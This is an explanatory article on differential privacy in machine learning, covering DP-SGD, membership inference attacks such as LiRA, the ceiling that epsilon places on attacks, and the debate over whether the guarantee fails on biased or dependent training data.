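# Differential privacy on biased data and the exposure of minority-class records to membership inference

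## What differential privacy promises and how membership inference tests it

A procedure that takes in data and produces a result satisfies differential privacy (DP) if adding, removing or replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by only a limited amount. The idea comes from databases, where the result might be the average bill at a hospital. In machine learning, the procedure is training and the result is the model. Membership inference is the attack that tests the DP guarantee most directly. The attacker has access to a model and tries to tell whether a particular record was in its training data. A successful attack can do real harm. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

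If one record barely changes which model training produces, nobody can learn much from the model about whether that record was used. Researchers agree on this, but they disagree about biased training data and about records from small classes or groups, which are often the easiest to identify as training data. Some argue that the differential privacy guarantee fails in these cases, some that it holds and membership inference attacks detect something else, and others that it holds but protects records unequally.

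### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) largely determines how strong the privacy guarantee is. Suppose δ is zero and training without Ana's record produces a certain kind of model 1% of the time. With her record in the data, that share can rise to 1.1% at epsilon 0.1 and to 2.7% at epsilon 1. At epsilon 8, the factor e^ε is close to 3,000, and the share can rise to 99.97%. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts usually keep epsilon below 1 for simple database queries, while deep learning commonly tolerates values up to 10 to preserve accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable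 Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best private model at an epsilon of about 1 classified 60% of images correctly, and getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8. Models without privacy exceed 99%. Private training therefore usually uses moderate epsilons, roughly 1 to 10.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. The definition would permit a procedure that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ. Mechanisms in common use fail less severely, with a somewhat larger epsilon. Practitioners still keep delta below one divided by the number of records, and 0.00001 is a typical choice. Two epsilons are comparable only at the same delta. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic mechanism with epsilon 8 at a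 delta of one in a billion that can be more private in every respect than another with epsilon 6 at a delta of 0.00001.

Papers also differ on what makes two datasets neighbours. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds or removes one record. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) replaces one record with another, which keeps the dataset's size fixed. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so at the same epsilon the replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong.

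The inequality must hold for every dataset and every record, including imbalanced datasets and unusual records. It also holds against an attacker who already knows every other record in the data.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The trainer draws a small random batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which to move the model's parameters to reduce its error on the batch), takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this thousands of times. A single unusual record can have a very large gradient and noticeably change the model. Abadi and colleagues modified SGD to limit each record's influence, and the resulting method, DP-SGD, is still the standard way to train a private model.

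At each training step, the trainer includes each record in the batch independently with a small probability q and computes a separate gradient for every record included. It then clips the gradients, scaling any that are longer than a threshold C down to length C. With C equal to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.3 is unchanged. The trainer sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times C in each coordinate, divides by the expected batch size and updates the parameters. If σ is 4, the typical noise in any coordinate is four times the most that one record could contribute, but a direction shared by the gradients of hundreds of records can still be detectable in the sum.

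Every step leaks a little information, and a calculation called an accountant adds up the leakage over the whole run. Random batches reduce the leakage because any given record is absent from most steps. Abadi and colleagues work through a run with q at 1%, σ at 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001. The best general theorem of the time gave an epsilon of 9.34, and their accountant gave 1.26. The noise and the model were the same, so the difference came entirely from a better proof. Numerical accountants have since become so precise that Gomez and colleagues treat them as exact up to rounding.

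The accounting calculates epsilon from the sampling probability, the noise scale, the number of steps and delta, not from the records themselves, so a dataset with twenty records in its smallest class gets the same epsilon as a balanced one of the same size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that the standard analysis assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, whereas most real attackers see at most the finished model.

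### Three ways to guess membership

Researchers usually test membership inference with a game. Someone trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one. The attacker can query the model and has to say which kind of record it is. In nearly every attack, the attacker computes a score for each record and answers "member" if the score is above a threshold.

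The simplest membership inference attack is the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the training records, so the attacker labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low.

Shokri and colleagues introduced the shadow-model attack. The attacker gathers data that resemble the training data and trains several imitation models on parts of them. Because the attacker knows which records went into each imitation, they can train a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on records it was trained on. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank with a loan-approval model, where a competing bank could start from its own customers' data to build the imitations.

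*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduces the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. It also needs shadow models, but uses them one record at a time. The attacker trains many models with the record in question and many without it, fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on that record, and checks which curve better explains the confidence of the model under attack. This corrects for how difficult each record is to classify. A loss threshold cannot show whether a model trained on an easy photograph, because the loss is low either way.

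An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An advantage of 0 is no better than random guessing, and an advantage of 1 means the attack labels every record correctly.

Advantage is an average over records, and Carlini and colleagues object to relying on such averages. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else has the same average success as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user, but the first is a serious breach and the second is useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure how many members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging very few non-members, typically 0.1% of them. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and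 non-members, the loss-threshold attack was right 59.4% of the time, an advantage of about 0.19, but it found practically no members at a 0.1% false positive rate. At the same rate, the shadow-model attack found 0.3% of members and LiRA found 8.4%, although LiRA's overall accuracy was only 63.8%.

Even LiRA's figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez et al., 2026) still treats LiRA as the benchmark, but reports that it was much weaker when the model owner used ordinary measures against overfitting and the attacker had to set the threshold without seeing the target's training data. The paper also drops the assumption that half of all candidates are members. This matters because, if half are members, an attacker with a true positive rate of 8.4% and a false positive rate of 0.1% is right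 about 99% of the time when they answer "member". If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, they are right 46% of the time. The records that LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates also changed a good deal from one training run to the next, so a set of "vulnerable" records identified from one model may not hold for another.

### The ceiling on any attack

The definition of DP limits all of these attacks at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Take a dataset D that contains the record in question and a neighbour D′ that does not. Whatever method the attacker uses, some set S of models leads them to answer "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that training on D lands in S, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training on D′ does. The definition gives immediately

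TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, and for the models outside S. That gives a matching limit on the attacker's correct answers of "not a member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Add the two lines and write Adv for TPR − FPR. The result is 1 + Adv ≤ e^ε · (1 − Adv) + 2δ, which rearranges to

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues proved this bound for the game with the coin, assuming that members and non-members are independent draws from the same population. It is tighter than two earlier bounds. Yeom and colleagues had shown that advantage is at most e^ε − 1, but this exceeds 1 when epsilon is above 0.69, so it no longer constrains advantage. A later bound by Erlingsson and colleagues gives 0.63 at epsilon 1, compared with 0.46 for the bound by Humphries and colleagues.

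The table lists the ceiling for five values of epsilon, with delta at 0.00001. The last column gives the highest possible true positive rate for an attacker who wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members, calculated from whichever of the two inequalities above is stricter.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
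| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.76 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.96 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

At epsilon 0.1, the attacker can do little better than guess at random. Epsilon 1 looks worrying in the advantage column and quite safe in the last one, and both are correct because they describe different attacks. To reach an advantage of 0.46, the attacker would have to accept false positives on about 27% of non-members, while an attacker who wants to be nearly sure of each accusation can identify at most 27 members in every 10,000. At epsilon 4, the bound on advantage rules out very little, but confident identification is still capped at 5.5%. At epsilon 8, the theorem alone rules out almost nothing on either measure.

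### Why real attacks fall short of it

At high epsilon, the bound is loose partly because of how the guarantee is reported. DP-SGD's full trade-off between the attacker's two error rates gives much stronger protection than a single pair of epsilon and delta suggests. For one published training run, Gomez and colleagues compute that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can reach a true positive rate of at most 61%. The bound from the run's epsilon and delta alone is 99.95%. They also show that a single-parameter Gaussian formula fits such runs with virtually no error. Under that formula, the same run limits the attacker to a true positive rate of roughly 6% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) bounds the attacker's advantage directly from the noise rather than from epsilon and delta.

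The rest of the slack comes from the attackers. Researchers measure it with audits, in which they attack a private training procedure many times and use the error rates to find the smallest epsilon that could have produced them. With a strong enough attacker, the audits come close to the theory. Modi and colleagues report certified values within about 30% of the stated epsilon in a range of settings, including one where the attacker plants a record and freely controls its gradients. Better mathematics therefore cannot turn an epsilon of 8 into an epsilon of 1 for every dataset and every attacker. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large gap remains when the attacker sees only the finished model and cannot tamper with the gradients.

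Some published audit figures are too high. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors had tried several thresholds and reported the best result without correcting for the choice. Correcting for it lowered the measured epsilons by 5% to 93%. The mistake went unnoticed because most measured epsilons are so far below the theoretical bound that an inflated figure still looks plausible.

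Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, offer an explanation for the gap. The definition assumes the attacker knows every record but one, while a practical attacker might know only that the training data are a random half of some larger pool. That uncertainty makes the effect of any single record harder to detect. For one private mechanism, which picks at random from a list of options but favours the better ones, they calculate that a nominal epsilon of 7.5 can protect as well as an epsilon of 0.1 against such an attacker, at least on certain populations. The attacker would then be right at most 52.5% of the time, compared with a worst-case limit above 99.9%. The explanation is plausible, but the mechanism is not DP-SGD, and their simulations used training sets of only six records because the amount of computation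 grows exponentially.

An attack's poor performance does not guarantee privacy. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, warn that the failure of one attack does not show how a system would fare against another, and that many large deployments have ended up with parameters that give little if any meaningful privacy. The measured advantage of an attack is a lower bound on the true leakage, while the theorem gives an upper bound. At an epsilon of 8, the gap between the two can cover most of the possible range.

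### Three things called "biased data"

The phrase "DP on biased data" has at least three meanings in the literature, and much of the later disagreement depends on which one is meant.

The most familiar kind of bias is class imbalance, where some classes or groups have far fewer training records than others. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might learn from 9,800 photographs of light skin and 200 of dark skin. Truex and colleagues reported that minority groups in datasets skewed this way run a higher risk of membership inference. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests a reason. They added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the model's losses on each image were with and without it in the training data. The gap was near zero for ordinary images, somewhat larger for images of the same ten classes from a different source, and largest for images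 with deliberately wrong labels. Rare records are not quite the same as unusual ones, but a record from a tiny class may be exposed for a similar reason, because the training data contains few others like it.

Selection bias means that the training records come from a different population than the records with which the tester compares them: a model learns from the patients of one hospital, and every non-member in the test comes from some other hospital. (Dorseuil and colleagues use the same words for something unrelated, the habit of picking an attack's threshold after seeing the results.)

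Training records are dependent when knowing one tells you something about the others, as when a genetic dataset contains three siblings or a photo collection holds ten near-copies of one picture. For such cases DP offers a weaker guarantee called group privacy, which multiplies epsilon by k for a group of k records and also increases delta. Abadi and colleagues call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate for small groups at small epsilons, but the guarantee weakens quickly beyond that. Under an epsilon of 1, a set of five near-copies has an epsilon of 5, which raises the upper limit on advantage from 0.46 to about 0.99. Where one person contributes many records, the trainer can avoid the problem by treating all of that person's data as a single record, but this requires more noise or makes the model less accurate.

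The derivation of the ceiling compares training with a record to training without it, with everything else unchanged. Class imbalance does not affect this comparison, but selection bias does, because members and non-members then differ in more than membership. Selection bias and dependence are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Humphries and colleagues classify the hospital example as dependence because, when all the members come from one unknown hospital, each member reveals something about the others.

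## The view that the guarantee fails when training data are biased

Humphries and colleagues, who proved the ceiling on membership advantage, also argue that it does not apply to many real training sets, because organisations seldom collect records that are independent draws from one population. A hospital, for example, trains a model only on its own patients. An attacker who can tell from the model which hospital trained it can then guess that a particular patient of that hospital was in the training data. Differential privacy does not rule out this attack, because it limits what the model reveals about one record, and the attacker relies on what thousands of records reveal together.

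### A game with several populations

Humphries and colleagues turn the hospital example into a variant of the membership game. Suppose twenty hospitals have different kinds of patients. Someone picks one hospital at random, trains a model only on its patients, and flips a coin to decide whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or one from another hospital. The attacker knows what each hospital's patients are like, but not which hospital supplied the training data. Statisticians call this kind of distribution a mixture model.

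Choosing the hospital at random prevents the attacker from winning just by recognising where a record came from. If the members always came from hospital A and the non-members from hospital B, the attacker could win this way without looking at the model, and the result would show nothing about private training. Humphries and colleagues therefore ask for a fair game, in which the attacker's record has the same distribution whether it is a member or a non-member. The mixture game meets this condition, so before the attacker sees the model, a patient from any of the hospitals is as likely to be a member as a non-member. At epsilon 0 the model would contain no information about its training data and the advantage would be exactly 0, so any advantage above 0 comes from the model.

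### Where the proof needs independence

The proof of the ceiling first rewrites the original game. The new version draws n − 1 records, called the rest, and then two more, z and z′, from the same population. The model trains on the rest plus z if the coin lands heads, and on the rest plus z′ if it lands tails. In both cases the attacker sees z and must say whether it was in the training data.

In the next step of the proof, the attacker also learns the rest of the training set and z′. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so any limit on this attacker also limits attackers who know less. This attacker has to decide between two candidate training sets that differ in exactly one record. Those sets are neighbours, so the definition of DP applies to them directly and gives the ceiling.

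Independence matters only in the rewriting step. When all records are independent draws from one population, z's membership gives no information about the other records, so they can stay the same in both cases. In the mixture game, they depend on whether z is a member. If z is a patient of hospital A, the other training records all come from hospital A when z is a member and from some other hospital when z is not. The attacker must therefore distinguish two training sets that differ in all n records, and the DP inequality for neighbours does not directly limit how easy that is.

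The inequality still gives an indirect limit. Change the first training set into the second one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so n changes multiply it by at most e^(nε). With δ at zero, the limit on the attacker becomes

TPR ≤ e^(nε) · FPR

For 10,000 training records and an epsilon of 0.1, nε is 1,000 and the limit rules out nothing.

### Identical records

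Humphries and colleagues point out that the dependence can be as bad as the e^(nε) bound allows in the extreme case where all the records in a training set are identical.

For example, suppose every record in population A has the value 1 and every record in population B has the value 0. A data owner holds 100 records, all from one of the two populations, and publishes their sum with random noise. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, the usual choice for private counts, with a scale of 10. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 1, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero.

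The true sum is either 100 or 0. An attacker who holds a record with the value 1 answers "member" if the published number is above 50. The noise makes that answer wrong only 0.34% of the time in either case, so the advantage is 0.993, while the ceiling for epsilon 0.1 is 0.05. If the 100 records had been independent coin flips between 0 and 1, the sum would be around 50 whatever the value of any one record, and no attacker could exceed the ceiling.

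If the records are identical, the owner would need to divide epsilon by 100 to bring the advantage back under 0.05. The noise would then have a scale of 1,000, on a sum that cannot exceed 100. Humphries and colleagues make the same point about training. When all n records depend on each other, restoring the ceiling requires an epsilon of ε/n for the whole procedure, which would destroy the model's accuracy for any realistic n.

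### Group privacy

The argument that changes one dataset into another a record at a time is the proof of group privacy, and it applies equally to small groups. Suppose three siblings are in a genetic dataset and the procedure has an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001. Setting delta aside, removing each sibling changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. Removing all three therefore changes it by a factor of at most 1.65³, about 4.5, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.5. The deltas also add up, each multiplied by the factors from the earlier removals. Since 1 + 1.65 + 2.72 is about 5.4, the total delta is roughly 0.00005. The ceiling on an attacker's advantage in inferring whether the family took part is 0.64, compared with 0.24 for a single unrelated person.

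Delta can grow faster than epsilon as the group gets larger. For ten records at an epsilon of 1 and the same delta, the group epsilon is 10 and the group delta is about 0.13.

Most dependent records are only partly dependent, so the privacy loss lies between the guarantee for one record and the guarantee for the group. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives an example with two records, each a number between 0 and 1. Half of the second number comes from the first and half is random. If the first number rises from 0 to 1, the second rises by 0.5 on average, so the sum rises by 1.5 on average. Noise that would give a factor of e^ε for independent records gives e^(1.5ε) for these. Group privacy for two records would allow e^(2ε).

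### What the experiments found

Humphries and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data. They created 20 populations with the same inputs but different labels, so that an input in class 1 in the first population is in class 2 in the second, and so on. They trained a model on one population and drew non-members at random from all 20, so one in twenty non-members came from the members' own population. The model learned its population's labels and misclassified nearly every record from the others, so it had low loss on members and high loss on most non-members. The loss-threshold attack uses this difference to identify members. With 10,000 training records, it reached an advantage of 0.9, and the shadow-model attack did slightly better.

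They then used two real datasets. The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and is used to predict whether they reoffend within two years. Within each class, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split the records into two groups of similar people. They randomly chose one group as members, whose records trained the model, and the other as non-members. This gave 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members on Adult, and 2,059 of each on COMPAS. They trained a small neural network with a private optimiser, repeated every run 40 times, and compared the results with runs on random splits of the same data.

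The attacks did much better on the clusters than on the random splits. Their advantage reached about 0.7 at an epsilon of 0.1, where the ceiling is 0.05. On COMPAS it came close to 1 at an epsilon of 10.

Only the first of these two results exceeds the ceiling, because the ceiling at an epsilon of 10 is 0.9999. But the second may matter more in practice, because trainers who accept an epsilon of 8 rely mainly on real attacks being weak, not on the theorem. Humphries and colleagues note that earlier tests split a dataset at random into members and non-members, which roughly reproduces the independent case. On their account, the attacks looked weak partly because the tests contained no bias for them to exploit.

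The clusters are artificial, and the researchers say that such strong splits are very unlikely to occur naturally. They also tried a milder split, training a model on 10,000 high-school graduates from the Adult data, using 10,000 people with other levels of education as non-members, and deleting the education column. Both attacks did better than on a random split, but their advantage stayed below 0.15 at every epsilon. It exceeded the ceiling only when epsilon was below 0.1, and few private models have an epsilon that small.

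The model's owner would have had trouble noticing the problem. Owners commonly check for overfitting by comparing accuracy on the training records with accuracy on a held-out test set, and here the two were nearly the same because the test set also consisted of high-school graduates. An auditing tool that used only the owner's data would have missed the risk for the same reason. With the education column gone, the owner might not know that the data were skewed.

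The final version of the study, from 2023, adds training sets in which one gender or one level of education dominates, again with that attribute deleted. The results are mixed. When men dominated the training set, the advantage was negative, meaning the attack was wrong more often than random guessing. This is probably because a much smaller share of the women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so a model can classify many women correctly just by predicting a low income. The model then has lower loss on the women outside the training set than on the men in it, and the loss-threshold attack labels the wrong group as members. An attacker who knew this could reverse the answers, so a negative advantage is not evidence of privacy. It does show that bias alone does not make a standard attack succeed, because the group in the training data must also be the one that is easier for the model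 to classify.

The final version also uses naturally occurring differences between the patients of different hospitals, the students of different schools, one Texas health region and others, and the Adult data and another set of census records. These splits are closer to what a real data owner would have. In the Texas data, the bias gave the attacker only a modest gain. Humphries and colleagues conclude that dependence can greatly increase the success of attacks, and their cluster results support this. It is less clear how much dependence usually helps attackers, because the largest effects came from splits that the researchers designed to produce them.

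### The no-free-lunch theorem

The underlying idea predates membership inference on neural networks. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a theorem that no procedure can be both useful and private without some assumption about how the data arose or what the attacker already knows. Machanavajjhala (2012) explains the theorem step by step in a lecture with the same title as the paper, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*.

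A procedure is useful, in a minimal sense, if its output can be used to tell some datasets apart almost every time. A noisy count of cancer patients qualifies, because it can distinguish a database in which nobody has cancer from one in which everybody does. Now suppose that the real data are equally likely to be any one of these distinguishable datasets, and that the secret is which one. An attacker who could only guess the secret before seeing the output then knows it almost for certain. So for every useful procedure, differentially private or not, there is some way the data could have arisen that lets an attacker discover a secret. The example with identical records is the simplest version, with just two possible datasets.

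Avoiding the problem altogether would require the output to look nearly the same for any two datasets, however different. Machanavajjhala points out that the noise in a count would then have to be about as large as the number of people in the database.

The lecture also gives more ordinary cases than the theorem's distribution, which may seem contrived. In one, an agency publishes a table with two rows and two columns and adds Laplace noise to each of the four cells. For legal or contractual reasons, it also publishes the exact row and column totals. The true value of the bottom-right cell is 8. An attacker can read its noisy value directly, subtract either neighbouring cell's noisy value from the exact total of 10, or work back from the opposite corner using all the totals. Averaging these four separate estimates halves the typical error. The lecture extends this to a table of k cells, where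 the variance falls from 2/ε² to 2/(kε²). At an epsilon of 0.1, the typical error on one cell is about 14 people, but with 10,000 cells the attacker's error falls to 0.14 and the noise hides almost nothing.

The exact totals cause the failure. Two tables that differ in one person's record have different totals, so once the attacker knows the totals, at most one of them is still possible. Differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish tables that differ in one record, but the tables that remain possible differ in more than one. The same thing happens in the mixture game, where the attacker knows that all the records came from one hospital and can exclude every training set that mixes patients from two hospitals.

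Machanavajjhala's other example is a social network where someone publishes a noisy count of the links between two communities, and the secret is whether Alice and Bob were linked early on. If one early link makes others more likely, the network may end up with far more links if Alice and Bob were linked than if they were not. The difference can grow in proportion to the size of the network or faster, so noise meant to hide a single link cannot hide it.

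*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the theorem to Kifer and Machanavajjhala's objection to the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about how data are generated. In their next paper, Kifer and Machanavajjhala called privacy definitions without assumptions "a myth". By 2014, Chen and colleagues were writing that differential privacy fails to give the privacy it claims when data are correlated.

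### Independence of membership

Ninghui Li and his co-authors worked out precisely which assumption differential privacy needs in order to protect membership. *Membership Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and colleagues, 2013) starts from what the attacker believes. Before seeing the output, the attacker thinks a person is in the dataset with some probability p. Privacy means that the output cannot change this belief by much. Tramèr, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Privacy with Bounded Priors*, restate the condition: for a privacy parameter γ, the attacker's new belief can be at most the smaller of

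γ · p and (γ − 1 + p) / γ

At a γ of 1.25, a belief of 20% can rise to at most 25%, and a belief of 80% to at most 84%.

Li and his co-authors proved that a procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε exactly when it meets this condition with γ equal to e^ε for every attacker who believes that each person's membership is independent of everyone else's. (If the dataset has a fixed size, the attacker may also know the size.) Differential privacy does not guarantee this limit for attackers who believe that people join or stay out together. Kifer and Machanavajjhala reached a similar equivalence in 2012 with Pufferfish, a general framework in which the designer specifies which facts are secret and which attackers to consider. In that framework, differential privacy corresponds to attackers who believe that individuals' data are independent.

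The theorem also shows that the guarantee weakens when the inclusion of one record depends on the inclusion of another, not when records merely look alike. Suppose a pool contains ten near-copies of one photograph and the trainer decides on each copy with a separate coin flip. The attacker then cannot learn from nine copies whether the tenth is in the training data, and the usual ceiling still applies to it. If the trainer takes either all ten copies or none, evidence about any copy is evidence about the rest, and the ceiling applies only to the group. Lowy and colleagues use this distinction. They warn that DP guarantees become much weaker when data depend on each other and that independence may not hold in practice, but in their own game the training set is a random half of a larger pool whose records can depend on each other in any way.

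The choice of assumption can also benefit the data owner. Tramèr and colleagues keep the independence assumption but exclude attackers who are already nearly certain about the person. Guaranteeing that the attacker's belief at most doubles requires an epsilon of 0.69 under the general theorem, but 1.10 is enough if every uncertain belief starts at 50%. In their study of genetic data, the weaker requirement reduced the number of patients needed for the same balance between privacy and accuracy by up to 2,500.

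The independence assumption is also hardest to defend for genetic data. Li's 2023 conference keynote, *Membership Inference Attacks against Classifiers*, gives the example of deCODE Genetics in Iceland, which says it can use the full DNA sequences of 10,000 people to guess accurately the DNA of nearly all the other 320,000 or so people in the country, including those who never took part. In 2003 Iceland's supreme court ruled that a woman could block the transfer of her dead father's health records to a national database because they might reveal hereditary traits of her own. Li thinks differential privacy does not need to deal with correlations, since in his view a person's privacy is not violated if nobody uses their personal data. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) does address correlations, and examines how much a result computed on correlated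 data can reveal about one person, given only that the procedure satisfied a certain epsilon.

### From "does not bound" to "not broken"

Humphries and colleagues changed how they described their result between 2020 and 2023. The preprint was titled *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*. In its abstract, they reported cases where attacks "violated" the theoretical bounds of DP and concluded that DP can fail to protect against membership inference even at very small epsilons. They added that a data analyst may be virtually unable to determine whether a dataset is safe.

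The final version has the more neutral title *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* and states that differential privacy is not broken. It claims that tests which assume independent records can greatly underestimate attacks, and that without independence, protection against membership inference weakens in proportion to the size of the training set.

The later wording is more accurate. In every experiment, the training procedure satisfied the definition of differential privacy. The attacks exceeded only the upper bound on the attacker's advantage, which holds only if the records are also independent, as Humphries and colleagues had already noted in the preprint. A revision of the paper goes further and cites Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, who holds that it does not prevent every disclosure but ensures that a person's own record is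 not the cause. This is close to the position of the critics, who say that learning about a population is not a privacy breach.

The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about what people should expect from it. A patient who hears that a hospital trained its model with differential privacy may well conclude that nobody can use the model to find out that they were a patient there. Humphries and colleagues have shown that this conclusion is unsafe. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, takes the middle position that the guarantee remains valid when family members' data are highly correlated, but means less in practice.

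### Later extensions

Research since 2024 has mostly extended the argument instead of repeating the original experiments. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) uses a different measure, based on how much an output can leak about one entry of a database. It gives a numerical example in which a differentially private procedure leaks a large amount about single entries because the entries are correlated. The paper uses this example to dispute the common conclusion that differential privacy, as a property of the procedure alone, protects individuals well whatever the data look like.

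*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reproduces part of the effect with artificial data and DP-SGD. The members came from one bell-shaped distribution. The non-members came from the same distribution in some tests and from one with a different centre in others. The attack on the same kind of private model looked stronger when the centres differed. Unlike Humphries and colleagues, the researchers treat this as a measurement error to correct.

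More careful data collection cannot avoid the problem in graph data. A graph neural network learns from linked records, such as the users of a social network and their friendships, so the records are dependent by design. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites Humphries and colleagues for the point that attack success is informative about epsilon only when members and non-members are statistically interchangeable. It reports that nobody has yet established a formal link between attack success and DP guarantees for these networks.

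Other researchers now design their tests around the limitation. *DIME* (2026) introduces an attack on image-generating diffusion models and tests it on photographs of celebrities. The researchers put all the pictures of each celebrity on the same side of the split between members and non-members, reasoning that DP-SGD protects individual images but does not address the correlation between several images of one person. Without private training, DIME was clearly the strongest of five attacks, but all five fell to nearly random guessing under DP-SGD with 1,000 training images and epsilons of 1, 4 and 10. This is good evidence that DP-SGD hid individual photographs, even at an epsilon of 10. It leaves open the question that dependence raises, whether an attacker with many pictures of one celebrity could tell that the person was in the training data.

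## The view that the guarantee holds and the attacks detect something else

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a model. Its inventors never claimed that it stops an attacker from learning about that person in other ways. Its defenders think that attacks on models trained on biased data, including those of Humphries and colleagues, succeed in one of those other ways.

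Cynthia Dwork took this position in 2006, in the paper that named differential privacy, and added that staying out of the dataset would not prevent such disclosures. The paper also contains a proof, joint work with Moni Naor, that no procedure can publish useful statistics and also keep every attacker from learning anything new about anyone. Dwork's example was the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Someone who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from an accurate table of average heights, even though nobody measured Gross for the table.

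### A study of smoking

Dwork and her co-authors often use the example of a smoking study. In the version given by Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, a health insurer knows nothing about the link between smoking and lung disease until a clinical study finds it. The insurer then raises premiums for all smokers, including Alice. Alice is worse off because of the study, but she would be just as badly off if she had not taken part.

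Suppose the insurer put Alice's risk of lung disease at 5% before the study and 15% afterwards, and would have put it at 14.9% if the study had not included her record. The rise from 5% to 15% is what the insurer learned from the study. Differential privacy limits only the difference between 14.9% and 15%, which is what the insurer learned from Alice's participation.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned the comparison into a theorem. The attacker starts with any beliefs at all about the dataset, including beliefs about how the records depend on each other, and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing a published result. Now imagine that the attacker sees the same result, but knows that the procedure had replaced Alice's record with a fixed default value. If the procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and a delta of zero, the probability that the attacker gives to any statement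 about the data differs between the two cases by at most

e^ε − 1

At an epsilon of 0.1 the bound is 0.105, so an attacker who would be 50% sure of something without Alice's record can be at most 60.5% sure with it.

The theorem makes the meaning of the guarantee precise for every kind of data, but it offers little assurance about models with the usual settings. Like Yeom and colleagues' bound, its limit exceeds 1 once epsilon is above 0.69. The proof gives a slightly stronger result, that no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε), but that factor is already 7.4 at an epsilon of 1. When delta is above zero, the theorem also requires it to be very small. For 50,000 records and an epsilon of 0.1, delta must be below about 0.0000002, roughly one-fiftieth of the typical 0.00001.

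### Two ways to change a record

Tschantz, Sen and Datta argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that the dispute comes from two meanings of the word "change". Suppose Ada and her son Byron, who always have the same disease status, both answer a survey about a genetic disease. The organisers publish the number of people who have it, with enough Laplace noise for ε-differential privacy. If we compare surveys in which Ada has the disease with surveys in which she does not, Byron's answer differs as well, so the true count differs by 2 on average and the probability of a particular published number can differ by a factor of e^(2ε). If someone instead edits Ada's answer in the file and leaves Byron's alone, the count changes by 1 and the factor is at most e^ε.

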